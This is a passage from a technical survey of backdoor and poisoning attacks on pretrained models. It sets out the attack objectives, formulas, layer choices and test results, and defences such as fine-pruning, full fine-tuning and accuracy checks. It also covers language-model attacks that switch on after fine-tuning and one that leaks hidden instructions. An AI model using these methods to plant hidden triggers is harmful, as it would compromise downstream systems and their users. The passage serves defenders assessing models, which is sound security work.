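Later tests suggest that the hidden-trigger attack is fragile. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) re-created several poisoning attacks and averaged each over 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and images. In a setting close to the original, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time against a variant of AlexNet, an older network. Against ResNet-18, a more modern one, success fell as low as 18%. The paper also found that flipping and cropping the training images, a routine step in practice, greatly weakened every attack it tested.

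### Driving chosen neurons

An attacker can also match a few features instead of the whole vector. Jia and colleagues describe an attack, published by Liu and colleagues in 2018, in which the attacker inverts an existing classifier to generate a trigger and then retrains the classifier to respond to it.

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) adapts the approach to teacher models. The attacker first ranks the network's neurons to find ones that a defender is unlikely to remove and whose weights barely change when a user adapts the model. The attacker then searches for a trigger that minimises the gap between these neurons' current values and the desired values.

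The search also minimises the reproduction error of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. A defender can use an autoencoder as a filter because it reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly, so a low error makes the trigger more likely to pass. Finally, the attacker retrains part of the teacher on inputs reconstructed from the model itself instead of the original training data.

The tests covered faces, brain scans and heartbeat recordings. Wang and colleagues report that their changes raised attack success on images by 27.9% to 100% when defenders pruned or retrained the model. That range is for all the changes combined, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of matching selected neurons.

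The target-agnostic attack needs even less. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, assume that the attacker has only the public teacher. The attacker has no picture of the target, doesn't know the student's labels and can't change any weights. The method drives a single neuron $i$ in the last feature layer to a very large value and keeps the others at or below zero:

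$$L = \gamma \big(F(x)_i - 1000\big)^2 + \beta \sum_{l \neq i} \max\big(0, F(x)_l\big)^2$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two parts. The second part leaves out negative values because the network sets them to zero anyway.

This works because the student's classification layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. If only neuron $i$ is active, the class with the largest weight on that neuron gets the highest score. Suppose the weights are 0.02 for one employee and 0.01 for another. With the neuron at 1,000, their scores are 20 and 10. The student converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so the first employee becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the second.

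The attacker can't choose the employee but can try one neuron after another. VGG-Face has 4,096 neurons in the relevant layer, and Rezaei and Liu report that a few attempts are usually enough to trigger some class. The attacker can prepare the images once and use them against every student model that shares the same teacher model.

These images are adversarial examples, because nobody has altered the model. They produce one very large feature value and almost nothing else. An assessor who records features should find this pattern easier to spot than one that matches a real person's features.

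### Matching a preset vector

NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack) also needs no target images, but it does change the weights. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) pick an arbitrary vector and train the model to output it whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the input contains. In terms of the squared-error result, the attacker replaces the target's average $\mu$ with a point that belongs to no class. The attacker also continues the model's ordinary pretraining at the same time to keep its other features useful.

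The preset vector has no class at this stage. When a user later trains a classifier on the features, that classifier has to assign every possible vector to some class, including this one. The attacker finds out which class by giving the finished student an input that contains only the trigger. The class can change if the user retrains from a different random starting point.

Zhang and colleagues plant six triggers whose vectors are far apart, so that the model is likely to assign them to different classes. On two image models, VGGNet and the vision transformer ViT, their attack, NeuBA, succeeded 100% of the time for both classes in each of three tasks. On two language models, with unusual symbols or word fragments as triggers, it succeeded between 91.9% and 100% of the time. Users in these tests updated all the weights, so the backdoor didn't depend on frozen layers.

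The results make the attack look better than it is, because each task had only two classes and the researchers took the best result from five training runs for each class. An attacker who wants the model to identify them as one particular person among 65 employees would have only six triggers and no control over which employees those triggers map to. NeuBA suits someone who is content to cause some predictable error in many systems, but it is a poor choice for targeting a particular person.

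Zhang and colleagues also tested the target-agnostic attack, which they call the Softmax Attack. It succeeded between 4.0% and 92.2% of the time on the image models and at most 30.4% of the time on the language models. This was a difficult test because Rezaei and Liu designed their images for student models that keep the teacher's features frozen, but here the features changed after the attacker had computed the inputs.

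NeuBA worked less well on a version of VGGNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations to make training more stable. In two of the three tasks, all the triggers produced the same class. The backdoored model's batch normalisation parameters were also much larger than a clean model's. An assessor could check the weights for this, but would need a clean model of the same kind for comparison.

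### A different trigger for each input

*DSBA* (Dynamic Stealthy Backdoor Attack; Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) returns to cosine similarity and a chosen target but drops the fixed pattern. Instead, a second network, the generator, produces a faint pattern from each image and spreads it over that image. A penalty discourages changes of more than 8 on the 255-point scale.

In the first half of training, the attacker trains only the generator, mainly to keep its patterns invisible. In the second half, the attacker alternates between training the generator and the encoder. The encoder's matching objective compares each triggered image with the average features of three to five target images. Unlike BadEncoder, DSBA computes this average with the clean encoder, so the average stays fixed while the altered encoder changes. Another term keeps the features of clean images close to their original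 values.

The published formula for the generator's matching loss seems to have a sign error. Minimising it as printed would push triggered images away from the target, whereas the accompanying text describes bringing them closer.

DSBA also has a distribution term, meant to stop triggered images from standing out in feature space. It penalises differences in mean, variance and overall distribution shape between the features of clean and triggered images. In a plot of BadEncoder's features, triggered and clean images appear as two separate clusters, while with DSBA they appear as one.

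A working backdoor limits how closely the features of triggered images can match those of clean images overall. Suppose that a student assigns 10% of clean images and 99% of triggered images to the target class. The student's answer depends only on the features, so the two groups must have different feature distributions. At best, triggered images can resemble the clean images that belong to the target class, so an assessor should compare them with those.

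DSBA succeeded between 93.14% and 99.67% of the time across nine combinations of encoder and task. When the researchers removed the encoder's matching objective, success in the best case dropped from 99.67% to 51.25%. Removing the distribution term only lowered it to 99.51%, so hiding the features barely affected the attack's success. Beatrix, which detects anomalies in feature space, was about 97% accurate against BadEncoder and below 50% against DSBA.

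The faint patterns limit how an attacker can use DSBA. Someone has to run the generator on each image and alter the file before the student receives it, so a person cannot trigger the backdoor by wearing a printed sticker. The main difficulty for an assessor is that there is no single pattern to recover.

### Gathering features without naming a class

*The Eminence in Shadow* describes an objective that refers to no class and no preset vector. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, look for a faint pattern that makes the features of all triggered images resemble one another:

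$$L_{\text{agg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \neq y} \, \lVert F(x') - F(y') \rVert$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are two different images with the same pattern blended in, and the loss is the average distance between them. Minimising this loss reduces the spread among triggered images without specifying a target where they should gather.

Feng and colleagues argue that triggered images gather near the boundaries between classes, where there are few ordinary images. The search uses images from every class, and a meeting point close to one class would be far from the others. This is plausible when the pattern is faint and can't move features very far. However, the loss depends only on distances between triggered images, so a pattern that gathered them all in the middle of one class could score just as well. The paper's mathematical result doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the meeting point is balanced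 between classes.

The boundary matters for the second stage, when the attacker adds a few triggered images, labelled as the target class, to the victim's training data. Since few clean images lie near the boundary, a handful of poisoned ones can move it. On CIFAR-10, poisoning five of the 50,000 training images (0.01%) gave a success rate of 99.0%, compared with 39.1% for the next best method. The trigger also transferred to networks of a different type. When the attacker had neither the victim's data nor its architecture, the success rate on three transformer models was between 87.4% and 99.6%.

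Clean accuracy fell by up to 7.6 percentage points on TinyImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, so the paper's claim that it drops by less than 0.5% doesn't hold for all of its results.

Like feature collision, this attack relies on poisoned training data, so the attacker can't plant it in a teacher model before the target class exists. The attacker can compute the trigger before choosing a target, but has to choose one when labelling the poisoned images. A variant keeps the original labels.

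### The objectives side by side

| Objective | Target images needed | Do weights change? | Target class chosen in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error to the target's features (latent backdoor) | 1 to 50 in the tests | Yes, the attacker alters the teacher | Yes |
| Cosine similarity to the target's features (BadEncoder) | At least 1 that the student will recognise | Yes, the attacker alters the encoder | Yes |
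| Feature collision (hidden trigger) | Yes, to turn into poisoned images | Only through the victim's training | Yes |
| Chosen values for selected neurons (Wang and colleagues, 2020) | No original training images; uses reconstructed inputs | Yes, the attacker alters part of the teacher | Yes |
| One very active neuron (target-agnostic attack) | None | No | No |
| Preset vector (NeuBA) | None | Yes, the attacker alters the teacher | No, the student's training decides |
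| Cosine similarity with a trigger for each input (DSBA) | 3 to 5 | Yes, the attacker alters the encoder | Yes |
| Similarity among triggered images (*The Eminence in Shadow*) | None for the trigger search | Only through the victim's training | Not for the search, but before poisoning with changed labels |

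## Writing the match into the weights and choosing the layer

The trigger search produces a pattern that moves the features of stamped images towards the target's, but usually not all the way. Yao and colleagues close the remaining gap with a second optimisation, which keeps the pattern fixed and changes the teacher's weights. The attacker then removes the target's label and publishes the model.

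### A loss with two terms

The attacker first records the target's features at the matching layer. Yao and colleagues define the record as the vector with the smallest total distance to the features of the target's photographs. With squared error, this is their average, $\mu$. The attacker then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$J(\theta) = \ell\big(y, h_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta(x'), \mu\big)$$

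for every image $x$ in the target and non-target sets. Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the output of the whole network, including the temporary classification layer, and $y$ is the image's correct label. As before, $x'$ is the stamped image and $F_\theta$ gives the features at the matching layer.

The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean images. For a classifier, this is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it is near zero when the network is confident and right. The second term is the matching objective, weighted by $\lambda$. The matching term depends only on the first $K_t$ layers, so it changes only those, while the classification term can change every layer. Unlike Gu and colleagues' method, this training never pairs a stamped image with a false label.

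The attacker could have used a false label here, since the temporary layer has a label for the target. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, describes both options for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's classifier: train against a stand-in classifier, or measure the loss on features. A stand-in with a linear classification layer assigns everything on one side of a boundary to the target, including points far from any photograph of the target. The company's own layer has to separate the target from different people, so its boundaries lie elsewhere, and it may assign those distant points to someone else. Features close to $\mu$ are safer because any student that recognises the target well should accept them.

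Yao and colleagues describe $\mu$ as "recorded", but their notation makes it depend on the current weights, so it is unclear whether the attacker calculates it once or at every step. If it is calculated once, the target's real features can drift away from the recorded value as the weights change. If it is recalculated at every step, both sides of the comparison change. In either case, only the classification term constrains the target's features, and only loosely, by requiring the network to keep telling the target apart from the other classes. BadEncoder has a separate loss to keep the target's features in place, and its attack success rate fell to 59% without that loss.

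The attacker can also optimise the trigger and the weights together. Pang and colleagues found that this made backdoor attacks considerably more effective and harder to detect.

### What the update does to the three-pixel network

The three-pixel network from the trigger search shows why the loss needs its classification term. Suppose that the target's photograph is $(1, 1, 1)$, which has the features $(3, 2)$, and that pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the trigger sets the third pixel to 1. The two stamped images then have features $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. The attacker now replaces the weights $W$ with

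$$W_s = \begin{pmatrix} s & 0 & 3 - s \\ 0 & s & 2 - s \end{pmatrix}$$

With $s = 1$ this is the original network. The target's features stay at $(3, 2)$ for every $s$. The stamped images have features $(3,\ 2 - s)$ and $(3 - s,\ 2)$, so each is at distance $s$ from the target. Lowering $s$ moves them closer to the target, but it also changes the features of the clean images, which are $(s, 0)$ and $(0, s)$ when the third pixel is dark.

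| $s$ | Distance of each stamped image from the target | Distance between the two clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matching term alone would drive $s$ to 0, but the classification term penalises this because no classifier could then tell the two clean images apart. A later layer could scale up the features to restore the distance between the clean images, but this would also increase the gap between the stamped images and the target by the same factor.

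A non-linear network can avoid the conflict. Suppose the features are instead

$$F(x) = \big(\max(0, x_1 - x_3) + 3x_3,\ \ \max(0, x_2 - x_3) + 2x_3\big)$$

The clean images have a dark third pixel and keep their original features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The stamped images have a bright third pixel, which makes the first part of each feature zero, so both images have exactly the features $(3, 2)$. The network ignores the rest of the image when the trigger is present. The drawback is that it also maps any ordinary image with a bright third pixel to the target. A trigger with thousands of specific values rarely occurs by accident, so a real attacker can use this kind of switch with less effect on clean images.

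### Removing the target's label

The temporary classification layer has an output for the target, so the attacker replaces it with the teacher's original one. In the face experiment, the temporary layer has 32 outputs, for 31 celebrities and the target, and the original has 2,622. The earlier layers, which contain the match, stay as they are. The company will discard the restored layer when it adapts the teacher, so restoring it only affects how the teacher looks and performs before then.

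Restoring the original last layer may hurt the teacher's performance, because that layer fits the features of the clean network, which the attacker has since changed. Gao and colleagues therefore describe a step in which the attacker preferably retrains the restored layer. Yao and colleagues report the students' accuracy but not the restored teacher's. In the face experiment, the classification term covered only 31 of the 2,622 celebrities, so the loss did not directly preserve recognition of the rest. The mismatch between layer and features is probably worse in the iris experiment, where the attacker retrained the network on pictures of eyes and then put back a layer meant for whole faces.

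Testing a downloaded teacher on its advertised task is therefore worthwhile, even though the backdoor concerns a different one. If the teacher falls well short of its published accuracy, someone may have altered it. Normal accuracy is only weak evidence that the teacher is clean, since an attacker with the original training data can restore accuracy by repairing the last layer.

### When the student inherits the backdoor

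Yao and colleagues argue that the student must inherit the backdoor if the user freezes at least the first $K_t$ layers and includes the target class. Part of this is exact. The frozen layers reach the student unchanged, so a triggered input produces the same features at the matching layer in the student as in the teacher. (Networks with batch normalisation can be an exception, because their running averages may shift during training even when the weights don't. VGG-Face has no such layers.)

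The rest of the proof is informal, because later layers can separate points with similar features. Making the proof rigorous requires a limit on how much those layers magnify a small difference in features.

Let $u$ be the features of a photograph that the student correctly assigns to the target, and $v$ those of a triggered input, at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from $u$. Let $g$ be the student's later layers, which return one score per label, before the conversion to probabilities. Suppose these layers change their output by at most $L$ times the change in their input:

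$$\lVert g(u) - g(v) \rVert \le L\, \lVert u - v \rVert \le L\varepsilon$$

The smallest $L$ for which the first inequality always holds is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. The margin $M$ is the target's lead over its closest rival:

$$M = g_t(u) - \max_{j \neq t} g_j(u)$$

Moving from $u$ to $v$ can lower the target's score by some amount $a$ and raise a rival's by some amount $b$, which reduces the lead by $a + b$. The two changes together cannot exceed the total change in the scores, so $a^2 + b^2 \le (L\varepsilon)^2$. Under this limit, $a + b$ is largest when the two are equal, at $L\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ each, and their sum is then $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. The triggered input is therefore certain to receive the target's label if

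$$M > \sqrt{2}\, L\, \varepsilon$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this inequality for small changes to a network's input and uses it to guarantee that an attacker's change to an image can't alter the network's answer. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives a short derivation. Applied to the later layers alone, the same inequality guarantees that the remaining gap in features can't stop the backdoor from working.

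The attacker can reduce $\varepsilon$ but has no direct control over $L$ or $M$, which depend on how the company trains the later layers. If the attacker's photographs are so unusual that the student misclassifies them, the margin $M$ is negative, and even a perfect match leads to the wrong label.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks that end in a linear layer. If the company trains only that layer, and $w_j$ is the list of weights for label $j$, the triggered input is certain to beat label $j$ when the target's lead over $j$ exceeds $\lVert w_t - w_j \rVert\, \varepsilon$. This means the target's features must be closer to the triggered input's features than to the boundary between the two classes.

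The earlier student picks the closest match, and the target at $(3, 2)$ is 0.92 from a colleague at $(3.6, 1.3)$. The boundary lies halfway between them, so any triggered input within 0.46 of the target's features is certain to work. With no limit on pixel values, the trigger search left the stamped images at $(3.6, 1.3)$ and $(2.6, 2.3)$, which are 0.92 and 0.50 from the target, so neither meets this condition. The first image fails because it coincides with the colleague. The second still succeeds because it has moved away from the colleague, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

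The general formula is even more conservative. In this example, it guarantees success only up to a distance of about 0.06, because it doesn't account for the similarity between the two people's weights. In deep networks, the main difficulty is calculating $L$. A common method multiplies upper limits for the individual layers, which assumes that every layer magnifies the same difference as much as it can. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, in an ordinarily trained network, their calculated limit was about 40 times too high. An assessor who has a triggered input can use the inequality to confirm that the backdoor will work, but a failed check gives little information about whether it will.

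Some robust training could also help the attacker, judging from the inequality. Tsuzuku and colleagues' method adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong label during training, which forces the network to learn margins that withstand any change up to size $c$. If a company trained its later layers this way, a larger region around the target's features would lead to the target's label, so triggered inputs would need a less exact match. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Tsuzuku and colleagues studied altered inputs rather than backdoors.

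### Which layer to match

The attacker wants to match features at an early layer, because the user is more likely to retrain a late one, and retraining the matching layer can erase the match. Yao and colleagues therefore advise the attacker to find the earliest layer at which the weight update still converges, and to recommend that the user freeze at least that many layers. When Jin and colleagues adapted a CLIP encoder to aerial scenes and retrained every layer, the original latent attack succeeded only about 2% of the time.

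The earliest workable layer was late in all four networks. It was layer 3 of 4 for digits, layer 6 of 8 for traffic signs, and layer 14 of 16 for faces and irises. For traffic signs, this is the last convolutional layer, in which each feature depends on a patch of the image. For the other tasks, it is the first fully connected layer, in which each feature depends on the whole image. Matching at an earlier layer made the attack much less successful.

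Yao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of matching earlier layers mainly to the number of features. In VGG-Face, layer 14 produces 4,096 features, the convolutional layer before it produces about 25,000, and the first layer produces over three million. Matching that many features often kept the optimisation from converging with the data and computing power they had. They leave open whether an attacker with more of both could match an earlier layer.

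However, size can't be the whole explanation. In the digit network, the second layer outputs either 512 or 1,568 numbers, depending on how the network treats the edges of the image, while the layer that Yao and colleagues matched has 512.

Another obstacle is that a convolutional feature cannot respond to a trigger outside the patch of the image it depends on. In the first layer of VGG-Face, each patch is 3 pixels wide. The trigger is a square about 45 pixels wide in one corner, so it leaves about 96% of that layer's features unchanged. Those features could match the target's only if they were made alike for all images, which would ruin the network. The patches grow with each layer, but even at layer 13 they are 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so features near the opposite corner don't depend on the trigger until layer 14.

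This obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power, at least for a small trigger in one corner. It can sometimes be overcome, because the inheritance condition tolerates some mismatch, and the last convolutional layer did work for traffic signs. A trigger spread over the whole image, like the one in DSBA, would avoid the obstacle. An assessor therefore can't rule out the early layers for every version of the attack.

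The choice of layer also affects accuracy. Yao and colleagues varied both the matching layer and the number of frozen layers for faces and irises. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six cases.

| Task | Matching layer | Frozen layers | Clean accuracy, altered teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 14 | 14 | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| Faces | 14 | 15 | 91.4% | 97.4% |
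| Faces | 15 | 15 | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 14 | 14 | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Irises | 14 | 15 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| Irises | 15 | 15 | 90.8% | 90.4% |

(For the first row, the paper's main results give 97.4% for the clean teacher. The difference is too small to matter.)

With 15 frozen layers, moving the match from layer 14 to layer 15 raised the student model's accuracy by 2.6 points for faces and 1.7 points for irises. But if the user trains the last two layers instead of one, layer 15 is retrained and the match is no longer safe. The attacker has to weigh the risk that the user retrains the matching layer against the risk that the user notices a weak model.

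### Results on four tasks

Each main experiment used a randomly chosen target class. For digits, the teacher recognised 0 to 4 and the student 5 to 9. For traffic signs, the teacher recognised 43 classes of German signs and the student 17 classes of American signs. The face student recognised 65 people and the iris student 520. The attacker's images, the student's training images and the triggered inputs did not overlap.

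Most of the triggered inputs showed things the student had no label for, such as a 3 stamped with the trigger and given to a student that classifies only the digits 5 to 9. This corresponds to an intruder who is not on the staff list. Yao and colleagues also stamped the student's own test images, which corresponds to an employee impersonating a colleague, and reported matching success rates.

| Task | Success rate | Clean accuracy | Success rate, one target image | Clean accuracy, one target image | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
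|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 46.6% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 70.1% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 78.6% | 91.1% | 90.4% |

A student that guessed at random would choose the target 20% of the time for digits but only 0.2% of the time for irises, because the tasks have different numbers of classes. The 78.6% for irises with a single photograph is therefore much further above chance than the 46.6% for digits.

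The table also contradicts the conclusion of Yao and colleagues' proof that a triggered input reaches the target class with a probability equal to the student's classification accuracy. For digits with one target image, the student classified 97.5% of clean images correctly, but the attack worked less than half the time. For faces, the attack worked 100% of the time, while the student's accuracy was 91.8%.

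The margin condition explains why the two rates can differ. Clean accuracy averages over photographs scattered throughout the feature space, some close to a boundary, whereas triggered inputs all gather near one point. Almost all of them succeed if that point lies well inside the target's region, even in a student that makes many ordinary mistakes, and almost all fail if it lies outside. The averages for single images may therefore combine runs in which the trigger worked nearly every time with runs in which it hardly worked at all. Yao and colleagues give only the averages, but BadEncoder showed this pattern when Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks one at a time.

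### Outside photographs and several targets

In the tests with target images from outside sources, the attack succeeded at least 90.8% of the time, and the students' clean accuracies were 88.8% for traffic signs, 97.1% for politicians and 96.2% for irises. Yao and colleagues give no accuracies for students built from clean teachers in these tests, so the backdoor's effect on accuracy is unclear. The iris student also classified only 8 people and the politician student 13, far fewer than the main iris and face students.

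These tests relax the assumption that the attacker and the victim have similar photographs, but they still favour the attacker, who matched exactly the last layer that the user froze. They therefore do not show whether the attack works when a user ignores the instructions.

An attacker with several targets has to write a match for each one into the same weights, each with its own trigger. Success fell from nearly 100% with three politicians to about 60% with nine, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of making the optimisation converge for more triggers. The student's accuracy hardly changed, so an assessor couldn't have used it to tell how many backdoors the teacher contained.

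An attacker who is guessing may do better with more targets, despite the lower success rate. Suppose one of nine candidates will become president and all are equally likely. If the attacker installs backdoors for three of them, there is a one-in-three chance that the future president is included, so a triggered input would succeed with a probability of about 33%. With backdoors for all nine, the probability would be about 60%.

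### The cost in accuracy for faces

The attack roughly tripled the student's error rate on faces, from 2.6% to 8.2%, although Yao and colleagues state in their conference slides that it doesn't compromise student accuracy.

The backdoor may not account for all of this loss in accuracy. Before searching for the trigger, the attacker took a network trained on 2.6 million photographs and retrained it on only about 3,000, which showed 31 celebrities and the target. Retraining on so few people could make the features worse at distinguishing new faces, even without a trigger. For digits and traffic signs, the attacker used all of the teacher's training data, and accuracy did not fall. Retraining the teacher on the same 3,000 photographs without the matching term would show how much of the loss comes from the backdoor, but Yao and colleagues don't report that test.

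For irises, the comparison may favour the attacker. The attacker used about 8,000 iris images to retrain the altered teacher. If the clean teacher was the original face network, this extra training could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by the backdoor.

An assessor with a clean copy of the same teacher could build a student from each copy in the same way and compare the students' accuracy on clean inputs. This could detect a loss as large as the one for faces. On 500 photographs, error rates of 2.6% and 8.2% mean about 13 and 41 mistakes, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Such a gap would justify examining the teacher more closely, although careless retraining with no backdoor could also cause it. Equal accuracy would not rule out a backdoor, since in the main digit, traffic-sign and iris experiments the backdoored student was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

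## What further training does to the backdoor

A user who adapts a teacher changes some of its weights, which may remove a latent backdoor that the user never knew about. A single training step shows why the outcome varies. Training moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of the loss on the user's clean images, $g_c$. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when triggered inputs get the target label, and let $g_b$ be its gradient. After one step, the backdoor's loss is approximately

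$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_b = (0, 2)$, so the backdoor depends only on the second of two weights. A clean gradient of $(1, 0)$ leaves the backdoor unchanged. A clean gradient of $(1, -0.5)$ raises its loss by 0.1 and weakens it, while $(1, 0.5)$ lowers its loss by the same amount and strengthens it. The effect can change sign from one step to the next, so the formula can't predict the result of a whole training run. But it helps explain why clean training removes some backdoors, leaves others alone and activates a few.

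### Tuning more layers than the publisher recommends

Freezing a layer sets its part of the clean gradient to zero, which protects a match in the frozen layers. Yao and colleagues tested what happens when the user freezes fewer layers than the attacker expects. They matched features at layer 14 of the 16-layer face network and varied the number of frozen layers from 15 to 0. Whenever training changed a layer before the fourteenth, the attack success rate fell to 0%. Training on the user's photographs probably does nothing to preserve the match, so the features of triggered inputs and the target diverge as the early layers change.

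The defence reduces accuracy when data are scarce. With the same training photographs, the student became less accurate as more of its layers were tuned, because there were too few examples to set so many weights and it began to overfit.

As a compromise, Yao and colleagues suggest estimating the earliest layer that an attacker could match and tuning the layers after it. The user could estimate this by running the attack on the downloaded teacher. Taken literally, the advice would leave the backdoor in place, since tuning layers 15 and 16 doesn't disturb a match at layer 14. Tuning has to start at a layer before the matching one. The estimate is also reliable only if the real attacker has no better method and no more computing power than the user.

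A user with enough data can avoid the guesswork by tuning every layer. When Jin and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 on RESISC, a collection of aerial scenes in 45 classes, the latent backdoor succeeded 2.3% of the time, close to the 2.2% expected from random guessing.

### Removing inactive neurons

Clean training can leave some weights unchanged even when none are frozen. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If a neuron outputs zero for every clean image, the weights leading out of it get zero gradient and keep their values, unless the user also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights. A backdoor that relies on such neurons can survive, and Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only for the trigger.

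Fine-Pruning, a defence from 2018, targets these neurons. The defender deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images, then trains the network on clean data to restore its accuracy. Yao and colleagues found that this had no appreciable effect on the backdoor when they applied it to the teacher. On the face student, the attack success rate began to fall only after they had removed 25% of the neurons. By the end, according to the paper's text, the student's accuracy was below 11.5%. (A caption could also be read as saying that accuracy fell by 11 points.)

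The poor result makes sense for a latent backdoor. A triggered input produces nearly the same features as the target's photographs, so it activates much the same neurons at the matching layer. Deleting those neurons would also stop the student from recognising the target.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) presents an attack, DAR, that uses this overlap. The paper tests DAR against distillation, in which the user trains a second network to imitate the suspect one on clean images. Backdoors with conventional artificial triggers almost disappeared from the second network, but DAR still succeeded over 96% of the time in both pairs of networks tested. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image. The channels behind the conventional backdoors contributed very little to processing clean images, whereas DAR's contributed about as much as ordinary channels.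 Clean data can therefore pass on a backdoor if the backdoor shares enough of the network with the ordinary task.

### Attacks activated by fine-tuning

Some attackers use the victim's training to switch the backdoor on. In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) train a model to maximise the mutual information between its gradients on clean images and its gradients on triggered ones. In the formula above, this amounts to seeking a positive $g_b \cdot g_c$, although mutual information alone doesn't determine the sign. Before release, they also train the model to classify triggered images correctly. On handwritten digits, the trigger worked 0.16% of the time at release and 98.22% after fine-tuning on 100 clean images.

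The target in that test was a digit the model already recognised, so the test did not cover backdoors for absent classes. Ning and colleagues present their method as an advance on latent backdoors, which they criticise for assuming that the user keeps the feature-extracting layers fixed. However, their attacker needs data with a distribution similar to the victim's.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, developed FAB, a related attack on language models. The attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and alters the model so that unwanted behaviour appears after the real fine-tuning. They tested unsolicited advertising, refusal of requests and weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The attack still worked when they changed the user's dataset, the number of training steps and the learning-rate schedule. Li, Wang and colleagues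 (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, object that recent attacks of this kind assume access to the distribution of the user's data, and propose one intended to work without it.

Language-model backdoors can also survive fine-tuning without being activated by it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results ranging from erasure to full persistence for ordinary backdoors in AI agents. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaks a model's hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on news classification. The backdoored model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

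### How Poison-then-Hide survives full fine-tuning

Poison-then-Hide, the attack by Jin and colleagues, targets image encoders whose users may retrain every layer. Jin and colleagues fine-tune several copies of the encoder on a stand-in dataset to simulate users' retrained models, then look for a trigger that makes every copy predict the target class. The trigger therefore has to work across a range of possible weights, rather than match features in a single network. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the benign task that the victim is likely to have. Finally, the attacker suppresses the response to the trigger so that the released encoder appears clean.

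The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The attacker therefore has to alter image files, as with DSBA.

The main comparison used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The victim fine-tuned the whole network on RESISC, and the target class was "parking lot". The figures are averages over five runs.

| Attack | Success rate before fine-tuning | Success rate after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning |
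|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% | 92.87% |
| FAB, adapted to images | 97.25% | 22.40% | 92.98% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% | 93.08% |
| NeuBA (any wrong answer counts) | 97.81% | 7.46% | 92.57% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% | 92.46% |

The table shows that full fine-tuning, which removed the older attack, is no longer a safe general defence. The latent backdoor assumes frozen layers, but its result comes from a test where that assumption didn't hold. The table doesn't show which attack works better when the user follows the publisher's instructions.

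The advantage of Poison-then-Hide varied between models and tasks. The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time with a CLIP encoder on RESISC (with a margin of error of about 15 points) and 54.1% of the time with a smaller network adapted to house numbers. For tumour detection with ResNet-50, it reached 97.8%, but FAB and Hibernated Backdoor also exceeded 97%. That task has only two classes, and these figures include images the model would have assigned to the target class anyway.

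In a harder test, the attacker used images from RESISC and the victim used UC Merced, another collection of aerial scenes. By the stricter flip rate, Poison-then-Hide succeeded 87.5% of the time on ResNet-50, 48.9% on CLIP and 39.7% on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. The original latent attack stayed below 1% on all three. The attacker's images therefore do not have to come from the same source as the victim's.

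### What makes the backdoor last

Jin and colleagues ran two experiments to examine why the attack survives fine-tuning. In the first, they replaced the trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or a trigger from the original latent attack. All three could work well before fine-tuning, but their effect largely disappeared afterwards. This is good evidence that searching across simulated students matters.

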